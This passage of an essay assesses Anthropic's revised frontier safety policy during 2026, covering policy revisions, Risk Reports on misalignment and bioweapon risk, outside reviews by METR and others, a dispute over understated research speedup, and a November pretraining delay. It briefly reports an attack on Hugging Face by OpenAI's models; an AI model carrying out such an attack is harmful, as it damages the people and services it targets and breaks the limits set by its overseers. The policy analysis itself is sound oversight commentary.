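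A legal code still contains some of what Anthropic voluntarily gave up. Another commenter pointed out that signatories to the EU's Code of Practice may proceed with a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. Companies make that determination themselves, but a regulator can question it, and they cannot rewrite the rule when it becomes inconvenient.

### The new system in use

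Anthropic revised version 3.0 four times by July. Some of the changes gave others more power over the company. Under version 3.2, according to Anthropic's notes, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers. The July version, however, narrowed the threshold for AI research. A policy that is easy to revise can therefore become stricter or looser, so readers need to check each version for changes in either direction.

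By 2 April, little more than five weeks after publishing the roadmap, Anthropic had launched its experimental security projects and finished an internal report on how keeping data differently could improve its safeguards. It then replaced the first goal with more detailed ones. These tasks were not very demanding, so the later goals will show more clearly whether the prospect of public embarrassment is enough to get difficult work done.

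*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company's second, came out on 14 August, within the promised six months. In it, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also raised its rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons, after disclosing a gap in its classifiers that it had failed to notice for eleven months. Few companies would volunteer such a failure, especially in the safeguard they still promise to maintain, and the disclosure counts in favour of regular reports.

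The ratings also illustrate Painter's worry. A gradual scale can record an increase that a pass-or-fail threshold would miss, but the rise to "low" did not oblige Anthropic to stop anything. Williams and Freund had noted that the company could even judge the risk unacceptable in a published report and still defend releasing the model. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), his review of the August report, Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic conceded versions of his objections at several points but left its conclusions unchanged.

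Outside reviewers have had more effect than the policy required. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which Anthropic had no obligation to commission, found the February report's case inadequate. METR later published an updated version and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report in the ways it described.

But the terms of these reviews have varied. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. For its November study of AI research at the company, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions, so readers at least learned how much evidence was missing.

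That access led to the most serious criticism of the new system so far. METR thought the public version of the August report understated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, as Zinner also reports. The public version said the speedup was less than twofold, and according to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly twofold" would have been more informative.

Karnofsky had expected honest assessments to come more easily once they no longer carried severe consequences. This episode suggests that lighter consequences are not enough. Anthropic still had information to keep from competitors and was preparing to sell shares, and its public wording obscured how close it was to the threshold. The wording may well have been accurate, but it would fit a factor of 1.1 as well as the 1.97 METR calculated. Readers learned of the difference only because METR had seen both versions. Anthropic could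 have avoided the problem by publishing the estimate and its uncertainty.

Anthropic's November announcement that it had met the threshold was not very prominent either. The company disclosed it in an amended filing for investors, and two days later Zinner could find no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications and further reports would follow. If the main purpose of a threshold is now to inform other people, the company should probably tell them directly.

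### The delay announced in November 2026

Although Anthropic no longer promised to pause, Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that Anthropic wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time, and that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to safety projects.

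Few people would have predicted this from Anthropic's earlier statements. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), written a month before, concluded from the company's share prospectus that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did. In April, Mowshowitz had promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused "for an extended period, in a way that is importantly costly". It is debatable whether six weeks qualifies. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

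Dearnaley's odds help explain why a short delay can be easier to justify than an open-ended pause. Suppose that six weeks gives a rival a 10 percent chance of taking the lead, and that the extra safety work raises Anthropic's own chance of success from 80 percent to 80 + *x*. The delay is worthwhile when

0.9(80 + *x*) + 0.1 × 60 > 80,

which means that *x* has to be more than about 2.2 percentage points. Nobody else needs to join for that to pay off. The old policy treated a pause as something that might have to last until Anthropic met a standard it could not reach, and Karnofsky's arguments are much stronger against a pause of that kind.

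The early reaction to the delay did not look like the one Karnofsky had feared. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) gave the company's reason in its headline. None of the first five commenters on LessWrong called the delay alarmist, though two wondered whether it was sincere. But they are an unusually sympathetic audience, and only a few days had passed. Opinion had also changed since February. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, another of Mowshowitz's posts, describes how an open letter called for preparations to slow down, and how an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models then left many people far more alarmed. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei had himself called for a slowdown in September. Karnofsky had said that the case for a pause would depend on the evidence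 and the politics of the moment, so the reaction in November does not show that he was wrong in February.

The delay is good evidence that a company can act cautiously without a fixed threshold, but weaker evidence that it will do so reliably. Amodei did not attribute the decision to any rule in the policy, and Anthropic could have gone ahead in November without breaking one. OpenAI's slowdown in August came partly from a threshold it had set years before, so two quite different approaches each led to a delay of some weeks.

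It is also hard to confirm how much the delay set Anthropic back. One LessWrong commenter wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a sham, since Amodei had made the claim so publicly. Transferring more than 100 people would be very disruptive if done only for show, but outsiders cannot easily check what those people are now working on.

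If Anthropic starts training in January, it will be harder to tell why unless it says more about the standard it is trying to reach. Its safeguards may have become good enough, or it may have decided that it could not wait any longer. Karnofsky's objection to setting a threshold years ahead hardly applies to a model that is weeks away, so Anthropic could publish its criteria before training starts.
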